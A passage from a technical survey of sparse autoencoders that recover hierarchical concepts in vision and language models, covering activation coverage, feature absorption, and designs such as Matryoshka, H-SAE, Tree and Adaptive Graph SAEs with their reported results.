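where $a_v(x)$ is the child's activation strength on patch $x$. This is activation coverage with each patch weighted by how strongly it activates the child. For example, *owl* might be active on four patches with strengths 5, 4, 0.5 and 0.5, and *bird* on only the first two. Plain coverage is 0.5, but weighted coverage is $9/10 = 0.9$, because the two missed patches barely activated *owl*. If $C_{uv}$ reaches the threshold, $u$ becomes a parent of $v$, and a child may have as many parents as pass.

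Comparing activations by patch rather than by whole image helps prevent false links. A cow and the field around it appear in the same photographs, so whole-image activations could make *field* a parent of *cow*, but the cow and the field mostly occupy different patches. Patches don't separate an object from its parts, because a patch that shows a turtle's shell also shows a turtle. Wittenmayer and colleagues accept such links and count *turtle shell* as a child of *turtle*, so their graph mixes is-a relations with part-whole relations.

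They also use the graph to name features. A narrow feature's direction may contain only what its parents lack, much like the refinement from *animal* to *bird* in Park and colleagues' work. Comparing that direction alone with word vectors gives poor names, so they first add the parents' directions and the SAE's offset, then choose the word whose vector is closest to the sum.

The language model GPT-5.5 checked the direction of the links in 1,000 parent-child pairs, using five images for each feature. It identified a clear concept in both features for 727 pairs, and a clear parent and child in 376 of these. It chose the same parent as the graph in 300 of the 376, or 80 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But the 300 are only 41 per cent of the 727 pairs, and in nearly half of the 727 the model identified no clear parent-child relation in either direction.

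Grandien and colleagues turned this method into a longer recipe and applied it to a flat SAE with 6,144 features, trained on CLIP's vectors for whole images. The recipe has five steps:

1. Record which features are active on 500,000 images, and drop those active on fewer than 20, because coverage is unreliable for rare features.
2. Draw a link from $u$ to $v$ wherever the weighted coverage is at least 0.9.
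3. Keep only top-level features with at least five descendants, together with those descendants, since small isolated groups are usually noise.
4. Remove any feature whose children make up 5 per cent or more of the dictionary (about 307 features here), since such features are often active almost everywhere and have no clear meaning.
5. Delete every link that a longer path already implies.

About 2,120 features remained, roughly a third of the dictionary, with 3,011 links between them. A tree has fewer links than nodes, so many of these features must have more than one parent. Only 225 features had children, with 13 each on average. The longest chains had three or four levels, compared with six in WordNet's chain from *canary* to *animal*. Only about 80 features were at the third level or deeper. Applying the same method to DINOv2, a vision model trained without text or labels, gave a smaller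 graph of about 830 features.

Checking one parent-child pair at a time can miss a child's relationship to several parents together. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a child feature with three parents, in an SAE whose training includes a graph. The child was active on only 11, 38 and 5 per cent of the inputs that activated each parent, so no single parent was a good predictor of the child. All three parents were active together on more than 90 per cent of the child's inputs, and this combination identified the child far more precisely than any one parent did.

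### Why general features fall silent

A shallow graph does not prove that the network lacks intermediate concepts. Sparse training can remove the overlap between parent and child that the graph depends on. Suppose that 30 per cent of inputs show an animal and 10 per cent show a dog. Since every dog is an animal, the other 20 per cent show animals that are not dogs. An SAE can describe them in two ways:

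| | Other animals (20% of inputs) | Dogs (10% of inputs) | Active features per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | *animal* | *animal* and *dog* | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Absorption | *animal* | *dog* | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |

Absorption uses fewer active features without adding reconstruction error. Let $a$ and $r$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $a$ represents *animal* and $r$ represents what distinguishes dogs from other animals. The activation vector for a dog is then $a + r$. An SAE with separate features needs two active features to reconstruct this vector, one for $a$ and one for $r$. With absorption, the *dog* feature points along $(a+r)/\sqrt{2}$ and reconstructs the vector exactly on its own, with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$.

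The standard penalty sums activation strengths rather than counting active features, but it is also lower with absorption. It averages 0.4 per input with separate features and $0.2 + 0.1\sqrt{2} \approx 0.34$ with absorption. In SAEs with a fixed number of active features, absorption lets another feature activate on every dog input.

The encoder can achieve this with simple weights. If its row for *animal* is $a - r$, that feature's activation is $(a - r)\cdot(a + r) = 0$ on dogs and 1 on other animals. The feature now means "animal, but not dog", although its decoder direction is still $a$. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate it most would see various animals and probably label it *animal*.

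The activation coverage of *dog* by *animal* is now 0 rather than 1. A graph built from coverage would not link the two features, even though the network's own vector for a dog still contains the vector for an animal. With a threshold of 0.9, a link disappears once absorption affects more than a tenth of the child's inputs. Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens.

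Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a small experiment where they knew the true features. They built vectors from four directions at right angles to each other, one present in 25 per cent of inputs and the others in 5 per cent each, and trained an SAE with four features. When the four directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made one of the rare directions occur only with the common one. The SAE's feature for that rare direction now pointed along the sum of both, and its feature for the common direction no longer responded when the rare one was present. The features for the other two directions did not change.

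### Measuring absorption in language models

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues chose a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. The word "short" begins with "s", so a feature for "short" is a child of the feature for words beginning with "s". They studied Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for every layer of the model.

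One SAE had a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with "s", but it did not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead, and it had absorbed the information about the first letter. Its direction was only slightly aligned with a linear probe for "starts with s" (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's), but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "s" direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that pointed along the probe, switching it off had no significant effect.

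To count such cases, they find all the features that represent a letter, so that harmless splits do not count as absorption. They train a probe on one SAE feature, then a probe on two, and so on. If an extra feature raises the F-score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of the split. They then collect words for which none of these features activate but a probe on the full activation vector identifies the letter correctly.

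For each word, they estimate how much every active feature contributes to the model's answer. They record absorption if the feature that contributes most points at least slightly along the probe (a cosine above 0.025) and contributes at least 1.0 logit more than the next feature. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the full probe classifies correctly.

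"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Larger dictionaries have more narrow features, each of which can activate in place of a general one. Loosening the sparsity did not fix this. In sparse SAEs, the features for a word's first letter were usually right when active but missed many words. Those in denser SAEs caught more words but were wrong more often, and no SAE matched the linear probe.

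The true absorption rate is probably higher than measured. The method misses cases where several features share the absorbed information or where the main feature is only weakened. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that the model has already copied the letter to a later position in the text, and changing the original word's features no longer affects the answer. The thresholds were chosen by inspecting examples by hand, and results for spelling may not hold for concepts such as *animal*.

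Absorption might also help to recover the hierarchy it hides. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for features whose encoder and decoder do not match. In the dog example, the decoder directions of *animal* and *dog* have a cosine of 0.71, yet the two features are never active together. The researchers warn that such mismatches can have other causes, and leave the idea to future work.

### Parents that share no meaning with their children

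Activation coverage also produces false parent-child links. Cao and colleagues describe two in language-model SAEs they designed to assign children to parents during training, and they report similar errors in other SAEs.

In the first case, a feature was active on 20 per cent of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning. Its direction lay close to the one along which the activation vectors vary most. Most of the rarer, interpretable features were active only when it was active too, so it appeared to be the parent of almost everything. High frequency alone cannot explain this, because a feature active on a random fifth of tokens would cover only about a fifth of each child's inputs. Removing features with too many children, as Grandien and colleagues do, would exclude this one.

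It would not catch the second. A feature for expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays, had three apparent children. Two were special cases of time expressions, but the third was active on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". Its coverage was perfect only because the time feature was also slightly active on those words, and coverage counts any activation above zero. The weights of Wittenmayer and colleagues would not help either, since they depend on the child's strength, not the parent's. A higher cut-off for counting the parent as active might help, but the right level could differ between features.

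Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition, which requires both features to help rebuild the child concept:

$$S(p,c) = \min\big(d_c^{*}\cdot d_c,\ \ d_c^{*}\cdot d_p\big).$$

Here $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the decoder directions of the parent and child features, and $d_c^{*}$ is the true direction of the child concept. This true direction is estimated with a linear probe that separates the tokens on which the child is active from all others. The score is high only if both features point along $d_c^{*}$.

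In the absorption example, the true direction for dogs is $(a + r)/\sqrt{2}$. If the *animal* feature points along $a$ and the *dog* feature along $r$, both products and the score are 0.71. A political concept at right angles to the time feature would give a product of 0 for the parent, so the score would be 0 even with perfect coverage. In the real case, the two time-related children scored high and the political one scored much lower. The meaningless feature also had a very low correlation with the concepts of its ten best-covered children.

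Neither test is enough alone. Siblings such as *dog* and *cat* can both point along the animal direction, so a good reconstruction score does not show that one is the parent of the other. An absorbed pair can also pass the reconstruction test but fail the coverage test. If *dog* has absorbed *animal*, the products are 1 and 0.71, so the score is still 0.71, but the two features are never active together. Requiring both conditions removes false links but does not restore the links that absorption has hidden.

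The probe also learns from the SAE's own activations, so if the *dog* feature misses some dogs, the estimated direction reflects that error. In their larger tests, Cao and colleagues accept a pair if both features are among the five whose directions correlate most with the probe's. Whether a pair passes depends on how finely the dictionary splits concepts, since twenty features for dog breeds could easily push *animal* out of the top five for *poodle*.

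### The ImageNet hierarchy in a vision model

Another way to look for general concepts in a flat SAE is to compare each feature with a known hierarchy, such as WordNet. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a standard SAE with 12,288 features on each of DINOv2's 40 layers, using the vector that summarises the whole image. DINOv2 learns without labels, so any match with WordNet has to come from the images themselves.

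Each feature is assigned the most specific WordNet concept that includes all the ImageNet classes that activate it. The feature's ontological coverage is the share of ImageNet classes under that concept that activate the feature. The average number of steps between the activating classes and the concept shows how general the concept is. At layer 24, for instance, one feature was active on seven of ImageNet's 59 bird classes, so its coverage was 0.119.

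Most other features at that layer responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. Matches with WordNet became more common in later layers. At layer 36, 90 features responded to several classes and covered their shared concept completely, including features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. The summary vector of the earliest layers contained almost no information about the image. (The paper's discussion says that early layers match the hierarchy better, but its results show the opposite.)

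These 90 features are less than 1 per cent of the layer's dictionary, though a single error can sharply reduce a feature's coverage. If a feature were active on all 59 birds and one aeroplane, the concept shared by those images would include most of ImageNet, and the feature's coverage would fall from 1 to below 0.1. Small groups are also much easier to cover completely than large ones. Olson and colleagues give no figures for an untrained network or for shuffled labels, so it is unclear how many complete matches would occur by chance.

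The results suggest that a vision model can form some general concepts without labels and that a flat SAE can find them, but they do not show how these features relate to narrower ones. Olson and colleagues did not test whether the whale feature activates together with separate features for orcas and grey whales, or whether the dictionary has such features.

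## Training sparse autoencoders to learn a hierarchy

The training loss of a flat SAE rewards absorption, so a better search through the finished dictionary can only partly recover the missing links. Since late 2024, several groups have changed the training instead. Some designs only order features from general to specific, while others assign parents to features and learn the features and the links between them together.

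### Nested reconstructions

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, rebuilds each activation vector several times and uses more of its dictionary each time. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a series of dictionary sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ and add up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\lVert x - b - \sum_{j \le m_i} f_j(x)\, d_j \Big\rVert_2^2 .$$

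Here $f_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$, $d_j$ is its direction and $b$ is the offset. Every reconstruction uses the first $m_1$ features, and the first reconstruction uses only those, which favours features that are useful on many inputs. Later features only need to capture what the earlier ones miss. Keeping only the strongest activations in each batch makes the features sparse, and a small extra term revives features that have stopped activating.

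The dog example shows why this discourages absorption. The vector for a dog is again $a + r$, the *animal* direction plus a refinement at right angles to it, both of length 1. Suppose that the first reconstruction can use only the *animal* feature, which points along $a$, and the second can also use a *dog* feature. The errors on a dog are:

| | First reconstruction | Second reconstruction | Sum |
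|---|---|---|---|
| *animal* active, *dog* along $r$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *animal* active, *dog* along $(a+r)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| *animal* silent, *dog* along $(a+r)/\sqrt{2}$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A flat SAE has only the second reconstruction, where the first and third arrangements are equally accurate but the third is sparser, so training favours it. The first reconstruction adds a penalty of 1 for every dog on which *animal* doesn't activate. Absorption could still occur, because the SAE might use the spare feature to reduce an error elsewhere.

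The nested loss can also distort the general feature. If 10 per cent of inputs are dogs and 20 per cent are other animals, as in the earlier example, the sum of both errors is lowest when the *animal* direction tilts about 13 degrees towards $r$. The tilt improves the first reconstruction of dogs more than it worsens the reconstructions of other animals. In 2025, David Chanin and colleagues named this kind of merging between correlated features feature hedging.

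Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 features on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. The smallest of its five nested dictionaries had 2,048 features. With an average of 40 active features per token, it had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for a flat SAE of the same size. It needed an average of one feature per letter, rather than the flat SAE's three. However, it explained 70 per cent of the variance in the activations instead of 72, and took about 50 per cent longer to train. Most of its scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs often fell.

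For example, in a small model trained on children's stories, a flat SAE with 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". A flat SAE with 1,000 features had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue", and its general feature for female words did not respond to either name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features also had separate features for the two names, but its general feature still responded to both.

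Matryoshka training does not link the "Lily" feature to the feature for female words. A feature's position shows roughly how general it is, but researchers still have to find its parent using activation coverage or a similar measure. The order may also vary between runs, since Matryoshka training does not guarantee that the same useful features will reappear (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2025, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*).

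Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) use the name Matryoshka for a different kind of nesting in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. Each reconstruction can use the whole dictionary but has a different limit on the number of active features, and the limits are powers of two. They expect the tightest limits to select coarse concepts, but the dog example suggests otherwise. If only one feature can be active on a dog, separate features along $a$ and $r$ leave an error of 1, while an absorbed feature along $(a+r)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves none. This loss may therefore encourage absorption, which they did not measure.

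One of their SAEs with 6,144 features explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in CLIP's image vectors. But more than 1,000 of its features, about 17 per cent, were active on each image, and only 140 matched a word closely enough to be named reliably. The named features can still be useful. Strengthening *bearded* or *glasses* made a classifier of celebrity photographs more likely to label them "male", and strengthening *blonde* had the opposite effect.

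### Choosing features one at a time

A standard encoder computes the strength of every feature at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects features in sequence. It starts with the activation vector minus the offset and repeats three steps:

1. Multiply what remains of the vector by every feature's direction, and choose the feature with the largest product.
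2. Use that product as the feature's strength.
3. Subtract the feature's contribution, and continue with the remainder.

If $q$ is the remainder before a step and $d$ is the chosen direction, the new remainder is $q - (d\cdot q)\,d$. Because $d$ has length 1,

$$d \cdot \big(q - (d\cdot q)\,d\big) = d\cdot q - d\cdot q = 0,$$

so whatever the next feature explains is at right angles to the feature before it. Park and colleagues predicted the same relation between a parent and the refinement that leads to its child. For the vector $2a + r$, the algorithm first chooses *animal*, with a product of 2, and then explains the remaining $r$ with the refinement for dogs.

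Selecting features in sequence also lets siblings have similar directions. If the refinements for *dog* and *wolf* have a cosine similarity of 0.8, a standard encoder whose weights match these directions would give *wolf* a strength of 0.8 on every dog. Matching pursuit subtracts the refinement for *dog* first, which leaves nothing for *wolf* to reconstruct.

However, the algorithm selects the strongest feature rather than the most general one, so absorption is still possible. If the dictionary also contains a feature along $(2a + r)/\sqrt{5}$, its product with the vector is about 2.24, so the algorithm chooses it before *animal* and explains the whole vector in one step. When Cao and colleagues tested several designs on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions but did worse than a flat SAE on absorption and feature splitting. Its features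 were also harder to interpret.

Costa and colleagues trained their SAEs on four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2. Matching pursuit explained more of the variance than the alternatives with the same number of active features. The directions in its dictionary overlapped more than those of standard SAEs, but the features it selected for any one image overlapped less, as intended. An extra step never increases the error, so users can choose the number of active features after training. In flat SAEs trained with a fixed number of active features, adding more afterwards can increase the error.

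They also trained SAEs on CLIP's vectors for photographs and captions. Standard SAEs mostly learned features that respond only to images or only to text, whereas matching pursuit SAEs learned many that respond to both. These shared features would help in building an ontology, which needs one node for owls rather than one for pictures of owls and another for the word.

Costa and colleagues used only synthetic data to test whether this design recovers parents and children, so the evidence that it finds hierarchies in real models is indirect. They present the design as a way to examine assumptions about representations rather than as a better SAE, and warn that it may work poorly for flat or categorical concepts.

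### A small dictionary under each general feature

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the links into the network itself. Their H-SAE consists of an ordinary SAE for general concepts and a small SAE attached to each of its features. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in K(x)} \Big( z_j\, d_j + U_j\, s_j(V_j\, x) \Big),$$

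where $K(x)$ is the set of the $k$ strongest general features, and $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the strength and direction of feature $j$. The matrix $V_j$ compresses the activation vector to four or eight numbers, the small SAE $s_j$ reconstructs these with its single strongest sub-feature, and $U_j$ maps the result back to full size. The vector for a specific concept is thus its parent's vector plus a refinement, the arrangement that Park and colleagues derived. A sub-feature for corgis can be active only when the general feature for dogs is.

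The main part of the loss has two terms:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + 0.1\, \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{high}} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_{\text{high}}$ uses only the general features. Without the second term, a general feature could become a mere switch that turns on a small dictionary and represents nothing itself. Two smaller penalties encourage sparsity and keep the general features distinct.

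The largest version with full examples has about 16,000 general features with 16 sub-features each, or about 260,000 sub-features in total. It needs little extra computation, because only the 32 small dictionaries under the active general features run on each token. Muchane and colleagues trained their SAEs on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2-2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages.

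The H-SAE reconstructed the activations better than a flat SAE with the same number of general features. Part of this gain probably comes from having more features active, since the H-SAE can use up to 32 sub-features on top of its 32 general ones. It also had less absorption on the first-letter task. The researchers then translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest features on the last token of each version. The English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the flat SAE, so the H-SAE less often had separate features for the same thing in two languages.

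The evidence for the hierarchy consists of examples. One general feature responds to words about marriage and has sub-features for weddings, engagements and divorces. Another responds to question words and has sub-features for "what", "where" and "who". A third covers the San Francisco Bay Area and has a sub-feature for Stanford. Only the question-word example clearly shows an is-a relation, since Stanford is a place in the Bay Area and a divorce is not a kind of marriage. Activation coverage cannot show whether such links are correct, because the design forces it to be 100 per cent for every pair of general feature and sub-feature.

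### Dividing concepts that people have labelled

In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) apply the H-SAE to concepts that already have names. They start with an image classifier that predicts a set of labelled concepts, such as *fruit*, before it predicts the final answer. The classifier computes a separate vector for each concept. Their earlier method, Concept Splitting, trains a flat SAE on one concept's vectors and uses its features as labels for narrower concepts, such as *apple*. Their new method, Multi-Level Concept Splitting, replaces the flat SAE with a form of the H-SAE, which adds a further level, such as *red apple*. People can name each narrower concept by looking at the images that most activate its feature.

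A second classifier then learns the labelled and discovered concepts together. Besides kinds of fruit, its tree can include concepts that occur only when fruit is absent. Users can correct any concept in the tree, and the classifier updates its answer. For example, if a user marks an apple as present, the classifier can predict that there is fruit.

To test the discovered parts, Hill and colleagues withheld human labels for more specific concepts and matched them to the parts afterwards. They scored each match with ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.84 on the CUB bird photographs and 0.85 on a set of animal photographs, compared with 0.85 and 0.88 for Concept Splitting. These averages exclude parts that scored 0.7 or lower against every human label, so they don't measure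 how many of the discovered parts make sense.

The photograph datasets have no human labels for the third level, so Hill and colleagues could test it only on a synthetic dataset. The classifier identified the correct bird species in 73 per cent of the CUB photographs, compared with 80 per cent for an ordinary classifier without concepts. Correcting a discovered concept by hand often improved the final answers, but correcting some concepts had no effect or made the answers worse.

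A person supplies the top of the hierarchy, so the method does not have to search for a parent concept. But it divides a concept by whatever varies among that concept's vectors. For fruit, this may be the background or the lighting rather than the kind of fruit.

### Linking autoencoders of different sizes

Bricken and colleagues linked dictionaries of different sizes after training and found that the links did not form a tree. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train the dictionaries together so that the links form a tree. Their system, HSAE, is different from the similarly named H-SAE and consists of four complete SAEs with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each SAE has to reconstruct the activations on its own, and each feature in the three larger SAEs has at most one parent in the next smaller SAE.

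A penalty makes each parent resemble the sum of its children:

$$0.01\,\Big\lVert f_p(x)\,d_p - \sum_{c} f_c(x)\,d_c \Big\rVert_2^2 .$$

In a random 5 per cent of cases, the training also replaces a parent's contribution with that of its children, and the reconstruction still has to be accurate. Every 5,000 steps, each feature moves to the parent whose encoder weights are most similar to its own. The 20 per cent of features with the weakest matches remain without a parent, since not every concept has to belong to a hierarchy.

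The larger SAE cannot use the parent feature, so its *dog* feature has to supply all of $a + r$, not only the refinement $r$. If the *animal* feature in the smaller SAE supplies $a$, the squared difference between the two vectors is 1. It could fall to zero only if both features supplied the same vector, which would erase the distinction between *dog* and *animal*. The penalty therefore needs a small weight. It still discourages absorption, because the squared difference would be 2 if *animal* did not activate on dogs.

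Luo and colleagues trained the system on 100 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, with about 50 active features per token at each level. For comparison, they trained four separate SAEs and linked them afterwards by the same rule. The jointly trained features were active at the same time as their parents more often, and a language model judged more of their links valid. On an absorption test where 1 is the best score, the largest jointly trained SAE scored 0.92 and its separately trained counterpart scored 0.84. Both explained 71 per cent of the variance.

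The penalty mattered much more than the random replacement. Luo and colleagues measured how often a parent's activity differed from what its children's activity would predict. The mismatch was 21.3 with both mechanisms, 22.2 without the replacement and 29.7 without the penalty.

One tree starts with a feature for time. Below it are one feature for the scale of a day and another for longer periods. The day-scale feature divides into "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of the day such as mornings. But a parent feature need not be active when its child is, and Luo and colleagues cannot tell whether the remaining mismatches come from the method or from concepts that do not form a hierarchy.

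### A tree inside one dictionary

The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues, who identified the false parents that activation coverage produces, places parents and children in the same dictionary. It divides the features into layers and gives each feature a parent in an earlier layer, or none. A gate then controls each child:

$$f_c^{*}(x) = \begin{cases} f_c(x) & \text{if } f_p^{*}(x) > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

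The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the first layer alone, the first two layers together, and so on. This is the Matryoshka loss with layers as the nested dictionaries, but the gate makes absorption increase the loss more. If *animal* is inactive on a dog, its child *dog* cannot be active either, so the error is 2 in both reconstructions and the total is 4, compared with 2 in the Matryoshka SAE. A *dog* feature without a parent has no gate and can still absorb *animal*.

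A fixed tree would waste many features, because the children of a parent that is rarely active almost never have a chance to learn. Training therefore moves children that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens. For each parent, it adds up the reconstruction errors on the inputs where that parent is active. This total is high for parents that are often active or whose inputs are reconstructed badly. Training then assigns the children one at a time, each to the parent with the most error per child, counting the new child. If three parents have total errors of 12, 5 and 3, and there are four children to assign, the first parent receives three, the second receives one and the third receives none.

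This rule assigns children to parents with errors left to correct, regardless of meaning. Any shared meaning has to develop afterwards, as the child learns to correct its new parent's errors.

Cao and colleagues trained Tree SAEs with two and four layers and about 24,000 features on GPT-2 small. These did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and better than flat ones, and they reconstructed the activations better than both. To evaluate the links between parent and child features, the researchers sampled 100 frequently active features from each SAE, looked for their children, and counted the pairs that met both the coverage and reconstruction conditions. Tree SAEs produced substantially more such pairs than the other designs, but the test favours them because they are trained to meet both conditions.

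Features with the same parent were active together less than 3 per cent of the time, so the children seem to cover different cases. In one tree, a general feature has a child for company names, which has children of its own. But the Tree SAE has more permanently inactive features than the other designs, and some of its links fail the reconstruction condition. Cao and colleagues suggest replacing the strict gate with a softer one.

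### Choosing whole sets of parents

In all the designs with built-in links so far, a feature can have at most one parent, so a feature for pianos would have to go under either musical instruments or furniture. The Adaptive Graph SAE, which Shen, Cai and colleagues present in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, lets a feature have zero, one or several parents. It evaluates each possible set of parents as a whole instead of testing one link at a time.

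A set has to meet three conditions. All the parents must be active together on enough of the child's inputs, and the child must improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents already explain, which excludes duplicates. The parents' combined contribution must also resemble the child's:

$$S(c,P) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert z_c\, d_c - \sum_{p\in P} z_p\, d_p \big\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_c\, d_c \rVert_2^2} .$$

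Here $P$ is the set of parents, $z$ denotes strengths, $d$ denotes directions, and both averages cover the inputs on which the child is active. $P$ must beat each of its smaller subsets, including the empty one, and every other candidate set of the same size by a fixed margin.

Suppose that the *piano* feature contributes $m + u + r$, where $m$ represents *musical instrument*, $u$ represents *furniture*, and the three vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. With only one of the two parents, the score is $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$. With both, it is $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$, so the pair is the better choice. Adding an unrelated third parent that is active with strength 1 lowers the score back to $1/3$.

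Training alternates between updating the graph and updating the dictionary. An additional loss adjusts the features to fit the current links, and a repair step moves parent content out of the children. In the dog example, the *dog* feature has absorbed the parent content, so it contributes $a + r$ while *animal* is inactive. The repair moves $a$ to *animal*, which becomes active with strength 1, and leaves $r$ in *dog*, so the reconstruction does not change. The method then adds new features where errors persist and selects all the parent sets again. It stops when the graph and dictionary nearly stop changing.

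The repair depends on a link between the two features, and complete absorption prevents that link because the features are then never active together. The similarity score could also break links. If *piano* contributed only $r$, its score with both parents would be −2, so a child with none of its parents' content left would lose its links to them in the next round. In practice the process did settle, and by the fifth round the measured change in the graph had fallen to 3 per cent. When Shen and colleagues applied a single repair to a finished SAE, absorption fell from 42 to 28 per cent with almost no effect on the reconstruction.

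### Results on Gemma-2-2B

On Gemma-2-2B, the Adaptive Graph SAE ended with 30,720 features. About 65 per cent had neither parents nor children, 12 per cent had only children, and 23 per cent had at least one parent. Almost a quarter of the features with parents had more than one. The longest chain had nine levels, while the HSAE and the four-layer Tree SAE are limited to four.

The three-parent feature described earlier comes from this graph and responds to mentions of an appellant in a lawsuit. Its parents respond to the language of appeals courts, to forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and to the parties in a case. On new text, the three parents together scored 0.55 for similarity to the child, versus 0.45 for the best pair and 0.25 for the best single parent.

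Shen and colleagues also compared the links of several designs on the same model. They tested whether a link still predicts activity on new text and whether the child adds information beyond its parents. In a third test, a language model judged from the features' labels whether the link makes sense, without being told which design produced it. The table covers links to a single parent, except that the last column also includes links to several parents where a design has them.

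| Design | Absorption | Predicts activity | Adds information | Makes sense | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Graph SAE | 9.2% | 99.8% | 97.0% | 76.9% | 69.6% |
| HSAE | 10.2% | 92.9% | 92.1% | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| Flat SAE, graph added later | 51.4% | 71.5% | 75.5% | 69.1% | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka SAE, graph added later | 12.7% | 60.4% | 66.3% | 30.4% | 25.4% |
| Tree SAE | 5.1% | 24.6% | 24.1% | 23.3% | 18.8% |

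The first two tests resemble the conditions by which the Adaptive Graph SAE selects its links, so its high scores on them are not surprising. The judgement of meaning is more independent of those conditions, and there a flat SAE with a careful search came second. So a good search seems to matter at least as much as a hierarchical loss. Choosing whole parent sets also helped on a fixed dictionary, where the share of links to several parents that predicted activity on new text rose from 35 to 66 per cent.

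Low absorption did not guarantee good links. The Tree SAE had the least absorption, although it also used fewer active features, but its links were the worst. This contradicts Cao and colleagues, who found that its links were much better than those of Matryoshka SAEs. The two groups used different language models and tests, and each found that its own design was best.

Shen and colleagues also tested what individual features do to the model's output. For each of the 26 letters, they found the feature that best indicates that a word begins with it, then added the feature or switched it off (ablation) in 416 new prompts. They compared the results with those of a flat SAE:

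| Change to the best feature | Flat SAE | Adaptive Graph SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Adding it raises the letter's logit by | 4.22 | 4.79 |
| Switching it off lowers the logit by | 3.23 | 3.91 |

Both effects were stronger for 21 of the 26 letters. Random directions and unrelated features changed the logit by at most 0.14 on average. The advantage per feature was 21 per cent with only the best feature, but 5 per cent with the best two and less than 3 per cent with more. Less absorption could explain this pattern, since a flat SAE spreads information about a letter over several features. Matryoshka SAEs also reduce absorption, but this test did not include them. The test also changed single features for spelling, so it does not show whether following the links in the graph could remove a whole category, such as birds.

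### What each design assumes about the hierarchy

The designs impose very different shapes on the concepts they find:

| Design | Levels | Parents per feature | Can a child be active without its parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | one per nested dictionary | no links | yes |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | none fixed | no links | yes |
| H-SAE | two | one for every sub-feature | no |
| HSAE | four | none or one | yes |
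| Tree SAE | two or four in the tests | none or one | no |
| Adaptive Graph SAE | not fixed in advance | none, one or several | yes, on some inputs |

The H-SAE makes the strongest assumption, because it gives every general feature the same number of sub-features whether or not its concept has that many kinds. It would produce a two-level hierarchy even from random vectors, as clustering does. The HSAE always leaves a fifth of its candidate children without a parent, so this share reflects a setting rather than the model. In the Adaptive Graph SAE, the share of features without parents depends on the data as well as the chosen thresholds, so its figure of 65 per cent isolated features is more informative.

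The designs also differ in what happens when a user switches off a general feature. In the H-SAE and the Tree SAE, switching off *bird* closes the gates to every feature below it, which helps a user who wants to remove all birds from a model's output. In the HSAE, the features for owls and canaries belong to another autoencoder and stay active unless the user follows the links and switches them off too. The gates are less helpful when a link is wrong. If a feature for political parties sits below one for expressions of time, switching off the time feature also switches off the one for political parties.

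## Benchmarks in which the true hierarchy is known

The Tree SAE and Adaptive Graph SAE papers each found that their own design produced the best links. Tests on language models cannot easily settle such disputes, because nobody knows which hierarchy a language model contains. Researchers have therefore built tests with known answers. Some replace the neural network's activations with vectors generated from directions the researchers chose. Others train a network on a small world, such as a board game, whose concepts the researchers can list.

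### Small trees of made-up concepts

In the simplest tests, each concept is a direction, and a parent-child link means that the child can occur only when its parent does. Researchers create each activation vector by randomly choosing which concepts are present and adding up their directions. They then train an SAE on many such vectors and compare its features with the original concepts.

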